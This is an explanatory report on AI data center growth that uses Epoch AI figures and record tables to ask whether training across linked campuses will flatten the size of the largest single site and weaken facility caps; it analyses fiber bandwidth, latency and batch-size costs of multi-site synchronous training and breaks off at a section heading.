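# Will training AI across several linked campuses stop the largest single AI site from growing?

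## What is a single AI site, and what would it mean for its growth to flatten?

Companies train and run large AI models in data centers, which are buildings that hold specialised chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. The biggest have grown into campuses of many buildings, and a few now have enough electrical capacity for a mid-sized American city. Developers have also begun to link campuses with dedicated fiber-optic cable so that chips in several places can work on the same model. If that becomes normal, the size of any one campus may matter less. The questions for the years to the end of 2029, assuming governments pass no new rules before then, are whether linking will slow the growth of the largest single campus and whether its size will still be a sensible thing for a law or treaty to limit.

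### Where a site begins and ends

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers, built from satellite images, permits and company statements. It defines a data center as one or more buildings that run AI hardware, stand near each other and share a hardware owner or facility operator. Its rule of thumb is that the buildings are less than 10 km apart, but this is not a hard limit, and they need not share a network. "Site" and "campus" are interchangeable names for such a group.

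Applying the definition takes judgment. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, the Prometheus site that Meta is building in New Albany, Ohio, consists of weatherproof tents, ordinary data center buildings and colocation facilities (space in data centers that other companies own), spread along the full length of a business park. Epoch counts all of it as one site. A stricter rule, such as requiring one fence or one building owner, would split it into several. Ownership also matters. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that researchers looking for part of Prometheus found Amazon and Microsoft data centers in the same area. Those count separately.

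Defining a site by its network connections would give yet another answer. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes the network layer that connects the site's buildings. Meta uses the same layer to connect data center regions, at 16 to 48 petabits per second for each pair (a petabit is a million gigabits). A site defined as everything on that network could include buildings far from New Albany.

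AI training clusters have been physically expanding for some time. Meta (2025) recalls that when large language models took off in 2022, its training jobs tended to run on 128 GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI computing. Within weeks it needed thousands. In late 2023 it built two clusters of 24,000 chips, each designed to use all the power of one building. It then emptied five working data centers to make a single cluster of 129,000. Prometheus needed more power than one of Meta's standard groups of buildings could supply, which is why Meta used the tents and rented halls.

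### Megawatts and chips

A site's size in megawatts can mean either its IT power or its total facility power. IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers, network equipment and storage. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and other overhead. To convert IT power to total facility power, Epoch AI multiplies by 1.2 for hyperscalers (the giant cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and by 1.4 for most others. In its example from March 2026, the two buildings then running at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of total facility power.

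The difference between total facility power and IT power is large enough to cause mistakes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that at launch, the database tracked total facility power, which is typically about 1.3 times IT power. The database's current rankings use IT power, so a site listed at 1 GW in the launch announcement would be listed at roughly 770 MW today, even if the site hadn't changed.

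Both figures are estimates of capacity, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. Epoch AI often bases its estimates on the number and type of cooling units visible from above. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The true value for a site estimated at 1,000 MW could therefore be anywhere from about 700 to 1,400 MW, and two sites whose estimates differ by 20% could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

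Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, because some chips do far more work per watt than others. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the peak speed of a site's chips. Epoch AI counts one H100 as performing 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, the format it believes most frontier training uses. The 206 MW at Abilene supported about 5.04 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or 255,000 H100-equivalents. The two measures can rank sites differently. In Epoch AI's current table, Amazon's New Carlisle campus has more IT power than Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,019,000).

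### What the chips do

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. The chips take in a batch of data and calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would improve the model's performance on that batch. They use it to update the parameters, then move on to the next batch. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, was trained on batches of up to 63 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the whole run at about 235,000 updates.

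One way to divide this work is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch. With three groups and a batch of 60 million tokens, each might process 20 million. The groups then exchange and combine their gradients, a step called synchronization, and every copy makes the same update. Apart from rounding differences, the result is the same as if one group had processed the whole batch.

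The arithmetic is the same whether the groups of chips are in one hall or in different states, but links between sites can add delay. In ordinary synchronous training, no chip can start the next step until the slowest one has finished, and Meta found that a single slow GPU would hold up an entire cluster. Developers also split the model itself among chips, by dividing single calculations or by giving different layers to different machines. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a multi-site scheme that keeps this kind of splitting inside each site and uses only data parallelism between sites.

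All this describes pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model produces many attempts at a problem, a scoring procedure compares them, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. Much of the machine time goes into producing the attempts. Epoch AI explains that the machines doing this can use a copy of the model that is 2 to 5 updates out of date, so they don't have to stay synchronized with the machines that do the updating. Serving users requires even less coordination, because each request can go to any group of chips that holds a finished copy of the model.

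The value of a giant campus depends partly on the kind of computing it is used for. Pretraining gains most from having all the chips close together, but Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a very large future run to go to reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data.

### One developer or many

The terms for training AI in several places have no settled meanings. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use "distributed" for training in which a central entity coordinates chips at distant locations. Their examples include OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5. They use "decentralised" for training in which a community contributes the computing power without a central coordinator. They cite INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that contributors on different continents trained over ordinary internet connections. Epoch uses "decentralized"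 for both. "Multi-campus training" is a less ambiguous name for training by a single developer across its own or rented sites.

Training that pools computers over the internet is unlikely to affect the largest sites this decade. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the biggest such runs had used about a thousandth of the computing that went into leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. These runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs, but even at those rates they would need more than five years to catch up, and Epoch doubted that such projects could gather enough chips. The companies that can afford to link gigawatt campuses are also the ones building them.

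### What a facility cap would limit

A facility cap is a legal or treaty limit on the size of a single AI computing site. It is attractive largely because big sites need cooling equipment, backup generators and substations that anyone with satellite images can look for. Other proposals limit something other than site size. The essay *Keep the Future Human*, for example, suggests ceilings on the computation used to train a model and on how fast a system may run.

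Anyone drafting a facility cap has to choose a number, and the obvious baseline is the largest site existing or under construction. A limit far above that baseline would restrain nobody for years, while one far below it would force owners to switch off or dismantle working facilities, which cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power by Epoch AI's estimate. Whether the baseline includes unfinished sites makes a large difference, because the largest planned site in the database has about 1.8 times the IT power of the largest operating one.

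Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, a cap at twice today's record would start to limit the largest site in seven months, and a cap at eight times the record would do so in under two years. A cap would be easier to draft if growth flattened, but "flattened" has at least three meanings. The table gives a hypothetical example of each, in gigawatts of IT power.

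| Meaning of "flattening" | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest site stops growing | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The largest site grows more slowly than before | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The largest site grows more slowly than the largest linked network | site 1, network 2 | site 2, network 6 | site 4, network 18 |

A regulator has a fixed baseline only if the site stops growing entirely. In the slowing case, the site still adds a gigawatt every year while its growth rate falls from 100% to 50%, so a 3 GW cap would still bind in year 3. In the case where the site falls behind the network, it keeps doubling every year, but its share of the linked total drops from a half to a third and then to two ninths. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* describes something like this last case. It suggests that training across several locations may let runs outgrow the power available at any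 one site, while noting that companies still plan several multi-gigawatt data centers by 2030.

Whether a site has stopped growing can also depend on the unit of measurement. If an owner replaced every chip at a 1 GW site with chips that did twice as much work per watt, the site's power capacity would stay at 1 GW, but its computing capacity in H100-equivalents would double.

### A forecast and a measurement

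The question is both whether growth will slow and why. The largest site might stop growing because a utility cannot supply more power, or because money or chips run short. Linking would be the cause only if developers that could have built a bigger campus chose to spread the same chips over several, or if they stopped seeking more power at one location because they could use a second.

Whether or not the largest site keeps growing, its size may no longer be a good guide to how much power one training run can use. Under a cap of 1 GW per site, a developer with four linked sites of 0.9 GW each would comply at every site and could put as much as 3.6 GW into a single run. Spreading training over many smaller clusters also makes enforcement harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts it as a difficulty for some methods of checking compliance, though not for whistleblower programs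 or for tracking chips from owner to owner.

The figure can also be too high, because owners may divide a site among several customers or run many jobs at once. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2 in Memphis, currently the largest site: its owner SpaceXAI, the software company Cursor, and Anthropic. A tenant with a third of a 1.5 GW campus has only 0.5 GW to train on, even though the campus is well over the 1 GW limit.

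## How fast is the largest site growing, and what is already planned?

In August 2024 the largest known AI site had 237 MW of IT power. In late October 2026 the largest had 1,246 MW, a little over five times as much. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, at a rate Epoch AI put in June at 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. The difference, a factor of about 1.4 a year, comes from chips that do more work per watt.

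### How Epoch estimates the trends

Both trends begin with estimates of each site's IT power at different dates. The best estimates start from a known number of chips. SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2 in Memphis, disclosed in a stock-market filing that the first group of chips there had about 210 MW of server power. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to account for other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW. Few owners disclose this much, so most estimates use less direct evidence, such as cooling equipment.

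Epoch estimates a site's computing capacity from its power and the type of chips it uses. Unless the owner has named the chips, Epoch infers them from what the company was buying about three months before the site opened. Any error in the power estimate carries over into the capacity estimate, and a wrong guess about the chips adds further error.

Epoch then keeps only the largest site at each date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of its size. The computing trend had only ten observations when Epoch fitted it in June, and the power trend has only six. A line through those six gives a doubling time of 10.1 months, which agrees with Epoch's figure.

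To test how much data errors might matter, Epoch ran 1,000 simulations of the computing trend. Each one randomly shifted the sites' sizes and opening dates, identified the record holders again and fitted a new line. Epoch assumed that 80% of the time, its size estimates for record holders fall within a factor of 1.3 of the truth and its dates within three months, and it used wider margins for other sites. In the middle 90% of results, computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.3 to 5.1 a year, doubling every five to ten months. Epoch calls this an illustrative range, not a true confidence interval. At the slow end, computing capacity would be growing no faster than power.

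The power record also rises unevenly. It grew by only 17% between August 2024 and February 2025, but by 45% between December 2025 and March 2026. Six months without growth is therefore weak evidence that the trend has ended.

### Who has held the records

The table combines Epoch's two lists of record holders. A dash means that the site did not set that record on that date.

| Date | Site | Record IT power (MW) | Record computing capacity (H100-equivalents) |
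|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | – | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | – | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 626 | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | – | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 | 690,000 |
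| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | – | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| 19 October 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 | – |
| 28 October 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |

In early November 2026, New Carlisle, an Indiana campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic, was the largest AI site by power, while Colossus 2 was the largest by computing capacity. New Carlisle had grown from 910 to 1,037 MW on 19 October, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW on 6 November. Colossus 2 had about a third more computing capacity because its Nvidia chips supply roughly 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 790 for the Amazon-designed chips at New Carlisle.

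The disagreement ended when Epoch AI analysed a satellite image of Colossus 2 taken on 28 October. It now counts three buildings there as operational and ranks the site first on both measures. New Carlisle was therefore the largest site by power for nine days at most, and it may never have led, because the gap between the two sites is smaller than the usual error in either estimate.

### What is under construction

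Epoch also projects how large each site will be when its owner finishes building. The planned power figures in the table below come from the November ranking. The computing figures are slightly older and come from the June data and three Epoch AI site pages, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026), *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026).

| Site | Main users | Planned IT power (MW) | Planned computing capacity (millions of H100-equivalents) | Completion |
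|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | 2,263 | 4.5 | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,925 | 1.7 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 | 5.1 | 2028 |
| Hyperion | Meta | 1,632 | 3.7 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,531 | 1.8 | 2027 |

Fairwater Wisconsin, which Microsoft is also joining to other campuses, is due to reach its full size of 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. That is about 18 months after November 2026, when New Carlisle was at 1,037 MW. The planned increase is 1.13 doublings, or one doubling about every 16 months. If the largest site doubled every ten months instead, it would have about 3.6 GW by then.

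However, New Carlisle's 1,037 MW is a low starting point, because the trend line through the six earlier power records had already reached almost 1.3 GW by late October. Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW, is nearly on that line. Starting from Colossus 2 makes the planned slowdown sharper. The planned doubling time becomes 21 months, whereas doubling every ten months would lead to about 4.5 GW in May 2028, twice the size of Fairwater Wisconsin.

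The largest site's growth has not slowed yet, and current projections show no slowdown in the next few months. Winer reports in *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* (2026) that Epoch's latest projection for Colossus 2 is 1,776 MW in the first quarter of 2027, which would keep the record for largest site on its ten-month trend. The projected slowdown comes entirely after that, because Fairwater Wisconsin would be only 27% larger about 15 months later.

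Growth in computing capacity slows less than growth in power because sites that open later get better chips. The largest site's capacity would rise from 1.475 million H100-equivalents in October 2026 to 4.5 million in the second quarter of 2028, doubling about every 11 months, compared with every seven months on the past trend. Epoch's projections imply about 2,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt for Fairwater Wisconsin and 2,900 for Stargate New Mexico, compared with fewer than 1,200 at Colossus 2 today.

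### How well the projections have held up

In June 2026, however, Epoch expected that no site would have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2, then about to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. It expected growth to return to trend around the end of that year, when QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa (about 3.5 million H100-equivalents) and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana (3.7 million) were due to open.

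Colossus 2 grew by a third between June and late October, so the predicted stall did not happen. Epoch's June data had shown no further growth at the site because it left out an expansion that would set a new record within months. By August, Epoch was projecting 1.8 million H100-equivalents there for early 2027.

The predicted recovery has become less likely too. On 30 October Epoch cut its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids by 39%, to 2.25 million H100-equivalents. Hyperion is still on the list, but its 3.7 million would only loosely count as a "return to trend". Growth of 3.3 times a year would put the record at about 5.3 million at the start of 2028, and 3.7 million is near the bottom of Epoch's 90% prediction range for that date.

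Fairwater Wisconsin has slipped as well. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of total facility power by late 2027, when the fourth building was due to open, but warned that its estimates for this site were more speculative than most. The current projection is 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW of total power at Epoch's usual ratio, so the plan is now roughly a fifth smaller and about half a year later. Epoch put the site at 369 MW in July 2026, so Microsoft has to expand it about sixfold in less than two years. w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* reports that the first facility is running and that the company expects to finish a second next to it in 2028.

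These revisions show that Epoch has underestimated how fast an existing site could expand within a year and overestimated large projects due a year or two later. If both errors continue, the record will rise more smoothly than in the June projection, but the big jumps planned for 2028 could come late or be smaller than planned.

### Could the 2028 list be missing the largest site?

Epoch includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, which in practice limits its data to the next two or three years. It also tracks only an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, though it looks for the largest sites first and doubts that it has missed many of them.

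Whether a new site could still be built in time to change the 2028 record depends on how long construction takes. Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI measures these times from when land clearing or construction becomes visible to when total facility power first reaches 1 GW. Because it observes each site only when a new image or permit appears, a site may be well past 1 GW by the time Epoch AI records it.

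Colossus 2 shows how quickly a site can grow. Land clearing began at the end of February 2025, beside an existing building. The site had 239 MW of IT power less than eight months later, 946 MW after fifteen and a half months and 1,246 MW after twenty. SpaceX installed gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi to get power quickly. In a filing that Winer quotes, the company says it brought the first group of chips online in 91 days, against an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data center. It must have started counting well after the land clearing, which is one reason to compare build times only when a single observer has measured them.

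A developer that broke ground on a new campus in January 2027 and matched that pace would have about 1 GW by mid-May 2028, less than half of what Epoch projects for Fairwater Wisconsin. A new site is therefore unlikely to take the record before mid-2028. It is more plausible that an existing site will expand faster than expected, but to reach 4.5 GW by May 2028, Colossus 2 would have to add more than 2 GW a year, twice what it added in the year to October 2026. After reviewing every known site that might take the record, Epoch concluded in June that growth was unlikely to exceed the trend through 2028.

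Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has promised faster growth. On 6 December 2026 he wrote that Colossus 2 would be "~double that number within ~30 days", referring to Epoch's estimate of 1,246 MW. Winer calculates that this would be about 2.5 GW, which is larger than the planned size of Fairwater Wisconsin and would come about sixteen months earlier. Musk did not list the buildings involved, but ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reports that SpaceX plans to add two data centers in Southaven, Mississippi, to the project by the end of the year. These may account for much of the increase. If so, part of the new record would depend on whether Epoch counts buildings in two neighbouring towns as one site. Epoch's projection of 1,776 MW is a safer guide until new images appear, but one expansion of the kind Musk promises could easily overturn the 2028 ranking.

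The list becomes much less informative from late 2028, because developers still have time to start sites that would open by then. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that SpaceX alone had 3.6 GW under construction at existing and new sites in early November 2026. The company's target for 2027 is about 13 GW, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say they have identified more than 9 GW of it. These totals cover several campuses, so they could rise steeply while the largest campus grows much more slowly.

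One proposed SpaceX campus would be large enough to restore the trend. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) describes a site in Arizona for which the company has requested up to 6 GW. Even if that figure includes cooling, more than 4 GW would remain for computing at Epoch's usual ratio. The site is not among Epoch's five largest planned sites. At the end of November, the county had not yet approved it, the state's attorney general had asked for the vote to be delayed, and SpaceX was citing $3.6 billion of grid upgrades.

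Companies will probably build much less capacity than they have announced. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW announced since early 2021. Uptime expects half of them to be built and half of those to reach their planned capacity, and concludes that only 25% of the planned power will be in active use. This calculation seems to leave out the power used by campuses that open at less than full size, so 25% may be too low. Uptime's list also includes many projects that never broke ground, so 25% would be too low for the sites on Epoch's list. It is a more reasonable caution for Colossus 3, where a quarter of the announced 6 GW would be 1.5 GW, not much more than Colossus 2 has today.

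## How can distant campuses train one model in step, and what does the distance cost?

Epoch AI expects the largest campus by 2028 to have about 2.3 GW of IT power, so a developer that wanted three times as much for one training run would have to use several campuses. The most direct way to link them is ordinary synchronous training, in which the campuses exchange gradients after every batch. Chips may sit idle while they wait for gradients from other campuses, which can happen more than a million times in a long run. Methods such as DiLoCo reduce the waiting by exchanging updates rarely, but this changes how the model learns.

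### Delay from distance and delay from bandwidth

Light travels through glass fiber at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 5 microseconds per kilometre. A signal therefore takes at least 5 milliseconds (ms) to cover 1,000 km of ordinary fiber.

Bandwidth causes a separate delay: the time it takes to push all the data into the link. A gradient contains one number per parameter. At 16 bits per number, the gradient of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 is 10.7 terabits. An office internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would need 18 minutes to send it, while a link of 1 petabit per second would need 11 ms. Owners can shorten this delay by adding fibers and equipment. The time for one synchronization is roughly the sum of the two delays:

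synchronization time ≈ (5 microseconds × kilometres of fiber) + (parameters × bits per number ÷ bandwidth)

Distance slows training most when chips have to exchange data often. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that chips splitting a single calculation must exchange results after every one or two matrix multiplications. By its formula, a model with 120 layers needs at least 480 exchanges per update, which would add 2.4 seconds to every update at 5 ms each. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per update, so it is the natural choice between campuses.

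### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

In October 2025 Epoch AI worked through a design based on this principle. It picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a data center beside each one, with 4,800 km of fiber connecting the sites in a ring. Together the sites would have 10 GW of power, of which about 7.4 GW would go to IT equipment, enough for 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs.

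Epoch's hypothetical run lasts 100 days and trains a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. The largest model whose training details Epoch knew, Llama 4 Behemoth, has 2 trillion parameters. As a stress test, Epoch assumed the run was all pretraining, the hardest kind of training to spread across campuses.

With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run needs 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch rounded this to 5 seconds and limited each synchronization to 250 ms, so that the run would take only about 5% longer even if every chip stopped computing while synchronizing.

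To combine their gradients, each site splits its own into 23 parts and sends them around the ring in both directions. Each neighbour adds its own numbers before passing the parts on. By the end, every site has the full sum, and each link has carried about one gradient's worth of data, or 1.15 petabits, each way. This takes 192 ms on links of 6 petabits per second. Distance adds 24 ms and the switches add less than 1 ms. The total of 217 ms is within the limit and would lengthen the run by about four and a half days.

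Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but well below the 16 to 48 petabits per second that Meta uses between pairs of data center regions.

### What the network would cost

Epoch estimated that the network would cost about $410 million. Most of that is for burying the cable, at $53,000 per kilometre. The roughly 120 pairs of fibers inside add only $6,700 per kilometre. Switches at the 23 sites would cost another $120 million. The total is less than 1% of the $90 billion Epoch allowed for building the data centers, and the racks of chips would cost a further $150 billion.

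This budget omits long-haul transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. Using transceivers that carry 800 gigabits per second, the design needs 7,500 at each end of every link, or 345,000 in all. At a hypothetical $10,000 apiece, they would cost $3.5 billion. Epoch mentions amplifiers only in a footnote, at no more than $5 million for the whole network. At a typical spacing of one every 80 km on each fiber, that is about $340 per amplifier, which looks far too low. At $10,000 each, amplifiers would cost about $140 million.

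With those additions, the network costs about $4 billion, ten times Epoch's figure. This is more than 4% of the construction cost, but under 2% of the combined cost of construction and chips. Waiting could cost more than the network, because a 4.6% slowdown is equivalent to leaving roughly $10 billion of buildings and chips idle for the whole run.

### How much depends on the batch size

The design works mainly because its batches are so large. A bigger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but the benefit shrinks as the batch grows. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured where this happens. If *D*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest number of tokens that can bring a model to a given quality, a run with batch size *B* needs

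*D* = *D*<sub>min</sub> × (1 + *B* / *B*<sub>crit</sub>)

tokens to reach the same quality. At the critical batch size, *B*<sub>crit</sub>, the run needs twice the minimum. Beyond that point, larger batches use many more tokens and save little time. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data, and Epoch extended their formula to get 1.1 billion tokens.

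This is a very long extrapolation, since one of the larger models in the experiments had 3.3 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, a twenty-thousandth of the data in Epoch's run. Formulas that roughly agree at small scale can differ widely at much larger scale. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares several formulas for the optimal batch size, the one that gives the best result from a fixed amount of data. For 2,000 trillion tokens, a formula from DeepSeek gives a batch of 2.9 billion tokens, Schaipp's own gives about 300 million, and the one from Bergsma and colleagues gives about 45 million, assuming sequences of 2,048 tokens.

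The table shows the effect on Epoch's design of changing one assumption when chips do no computing during synchronization. The 356-million-token batch comes from a formula by Zhang and colleagues, which Bergsma and colleagues quote. It gives the batch size at which a run needs 20% more data than the minimum. The 63-million-token batch is the largest that DeepSeek-V3 used.

| Change to the design | Time per batch | Synchronization | Added training time |
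|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 s | 217 ms | 4.6% |
| Fiber route twice as long | 4.8 s | 241 ms | 5.1% |
| Twice the parameters, same computing per token | 4.8 s | 409 ms | 8.6% |
| Links of 1 petabit per second | 4.8 s | 1,177 ms | 25% |
| Batch of 356 million tokens | 1.5 s | 217 ms | 14% |
| Batch of 63 million tokens | 0.27 s | 217 ms | 80% |

Doubling the distance barely affects the slowdown, but smaller batches increase it because they leave less computing time between exchanges of the same size. A developer could compensate with more bandwidth. For the 356-million-token batch, links of about 22 petabits per second would bring the slowdown back to 5%. At the same hypothetical prices, that network would cost about $14 billion, or 6% of the cost of the buildings and chips. With batches below about 115 million tokens, the 24 ms of travel time alone slows training by more than 5%, so extra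 bandwidth can't bring the slowdown back to that level.

A single giant campus would also need large batches. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, each of 3.7 million GPUs gets only about 300 tokens. In its older analysis of data movement, Epoch AI assumed that batch sizes would grow slowly and found that three-month runs above 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations would lose efficiency wherever the chips were. The 10 GW run uses 5 × 10<sup>28</sup>. With a formula from Zhang and colleagues, the limit rose to about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. If batches can't grow much, very large pretraining runs will lose efficiency even on one campus, and distance will increase the loss.

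### Overlap and lost packets

The percentages in the table are worst cases, because sites can compute and communicate at the same time. Each site calculates the gradient from the model's last layer back to the first, so it can start sending the last layers' numbers while it works on the rest. If the whole exchange finishes while the sites are still computing, the slowdown almost disappears. The 356-million-token batch leaves plenty of time for this, since the exchange takes 217 ms out of 1.5 seconds, but the 63-million-token batch leaves very little.

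Overlap can cause packet loss, as Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*. Gradients from a distant site can arrive while chips at the receiving site are exchanging a burst of local data. The switch then runs out of memory and drops packets, and the sender detects the loss only after a long round trip. In a simulation of two sites 5 ms apart, the switch dropped about 91% of the packets in a transfer during one such collision, which lengthened the transfer from 19.8 ms to 32.5 ms.

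Their remedy is to store the overflow in spare memory at the receiving site until the burst passes. In larger simulations, this shortened whole training steps by up to about 5%. Collisions can therefore add about as much time as Epoch allows for all synchronization, but developers can avoid most of this delay without redesigning their training.

Packets also get lost on the way. Epoch assumed fewer than one wrong bit in 10<sup>15</sup>, or about one repeated packet per synchronization, but loss rates on real links vary widely. In *SDR-RDMA*, Khalilov, Shen and colleagues (2025) sent data between two Swiss data centers about 350 km apart over an internet provider's optical connection. They lost between one packet in 10,000 and one in 100 when the packets were small, and sometimes more than one in ten when the packets were larger. They contrast this with private optical networks, which can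 lose as few as one packet in 100 million.

Even at that rate, each of Epoch's links would lose hundreds of packets per synchronization, because a gradient fills about 35 billion 4-kilobyte packets. But neighbouring sites in the ring are about 210 km apart on average, so resending a packet adds only about 2 ms. If a loss held up all 22 steps around the ring, synchronization would take 46 ms longer, or 1% of the time per batch. Khalilov and colleagues also tested erasure coding, which sends redundant data so that the receiver can rebuild lost packets without having them resent. It worked better than resending for messages that are short relative to the distance, but worse for very long ones.

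### Tests over real fiber

Nvidia has tried synchronous training over a distance about a fifth the length of Epoch's ring. It trained Nemotron-4 340B, a 340-billion-parameter model, on 3,072 GPUs in one Chicago data center, then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split system kept over 96% of the original speed. The share of the chips' peak performance that went into training fell from 51% to 49%.

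Two techniques account for much of this. Each data center first combined the gradients from its own GPUs, so only the combined result had to cross the long link. The software also split that traffic into pieces and sent them while the chips were computing.

The measured round trip was 21 ms, about twice what 1,000 km of fiber would give. The cable's route was probably much longer than the distance between the cities, and the equipment may have added some delay. If real routes were also twice as long in Epoch's design, the slowdown would still be only about 5%. It is harder to extrapolate from the test to the size of Epoch's run, which has about 1,200 times as many GPUs, over 200 times as many parameters and 23 sites instead of two. Nvidia's account omits the link's bandwidth and the batch size, so it is unclear how close the test came to its limits.

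In 2026, the cloud company WhiteFiber opened a shorter commercial link, with published specifications, between two data centers 83 km apart, using 12 strands of leased fiber. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the link carries 136 terabits per second with a guaranteed round trip of 0.9 ms. Light alone needs 0.83 ms, so the equipment adds less than 0.1 ms. DeepSeek-V3's gradient would cross this link in about 79 ms. The gradient of Epoch's 72-trillion-parameter model would take 8.5 seconds, longer than it takes to compute a whole batch.

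Some researchers still consider synchronous training over long distances impractical. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) calls it infeasible over wide-area networks, and *GeoPipe* (2025) describes dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centers as impractical. Both objections concern links with much less bandwidth than those in Epoch's design. The GeoPipe experiment used a link of 3.2 terabits per second over 120 km, which would take six minutes to send the gradient in Epoch's design. Synchronous training is impractical on such links, but the objection is weaker for a company that is already spending tens of billions of dollars on campuses and can afford its own fiber.

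### How perfect does the link have to be?

Telecom engineers design long-haul links to be free of errors 99.999% of the time. If each of Epoch's 23 links met that standard independently, at least one would be out for a total of about 33 minutes in 100 days. The standard covers signal quality but not severed cables, which could take hours to repair.

In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) asks whether training needs such good links. The study simulates four sites that occasionally exchange DiLoCo-style updates through a hub instead of exchanging gradients after every batch. On a small task, 5 bits per number were enough, and sending 5 bits instead of 16 tripled the rate of updates over 1,000 km of fiber. Training also tolerated each site missing 2% of the exchanges, but designing the link to allow those losses raised the update rate by only another 6%. If gradients in synchronous training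 could be compressed as much, the bandwidth delay in Epoch's design would fall from 192 ms to about 64 ms.

Certain errors are much more dangerous than missing data. Reddy's format stores numbers in blocks of 32 that share a scale factor. An error in one number's bits acts like a little extra noise, but an error in the scale factor distorts the whole block. In a 70-million-parameter language model, one error per million scale bits ended the run. Small errors can also build up when they differ between sites, because the copies of the model drift apart. In one test, the penalty grew from 0.8% after 40 exchanges to 28.6% after 640. Regularly sending every site an exact copy brought it back to about 1%.

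The figures of 5 bits and 2% come from a network with only 22,000 parameters, and the language-model runs covered only early training, so these tests are too small to establish what a frontier run would need. At 16 bits per number, the simulation's error-free link carries about 830 gigabits per second on each wavelength over 1,000 km, which supports Epoch's assumption of 800.

### Equipment for joining sites

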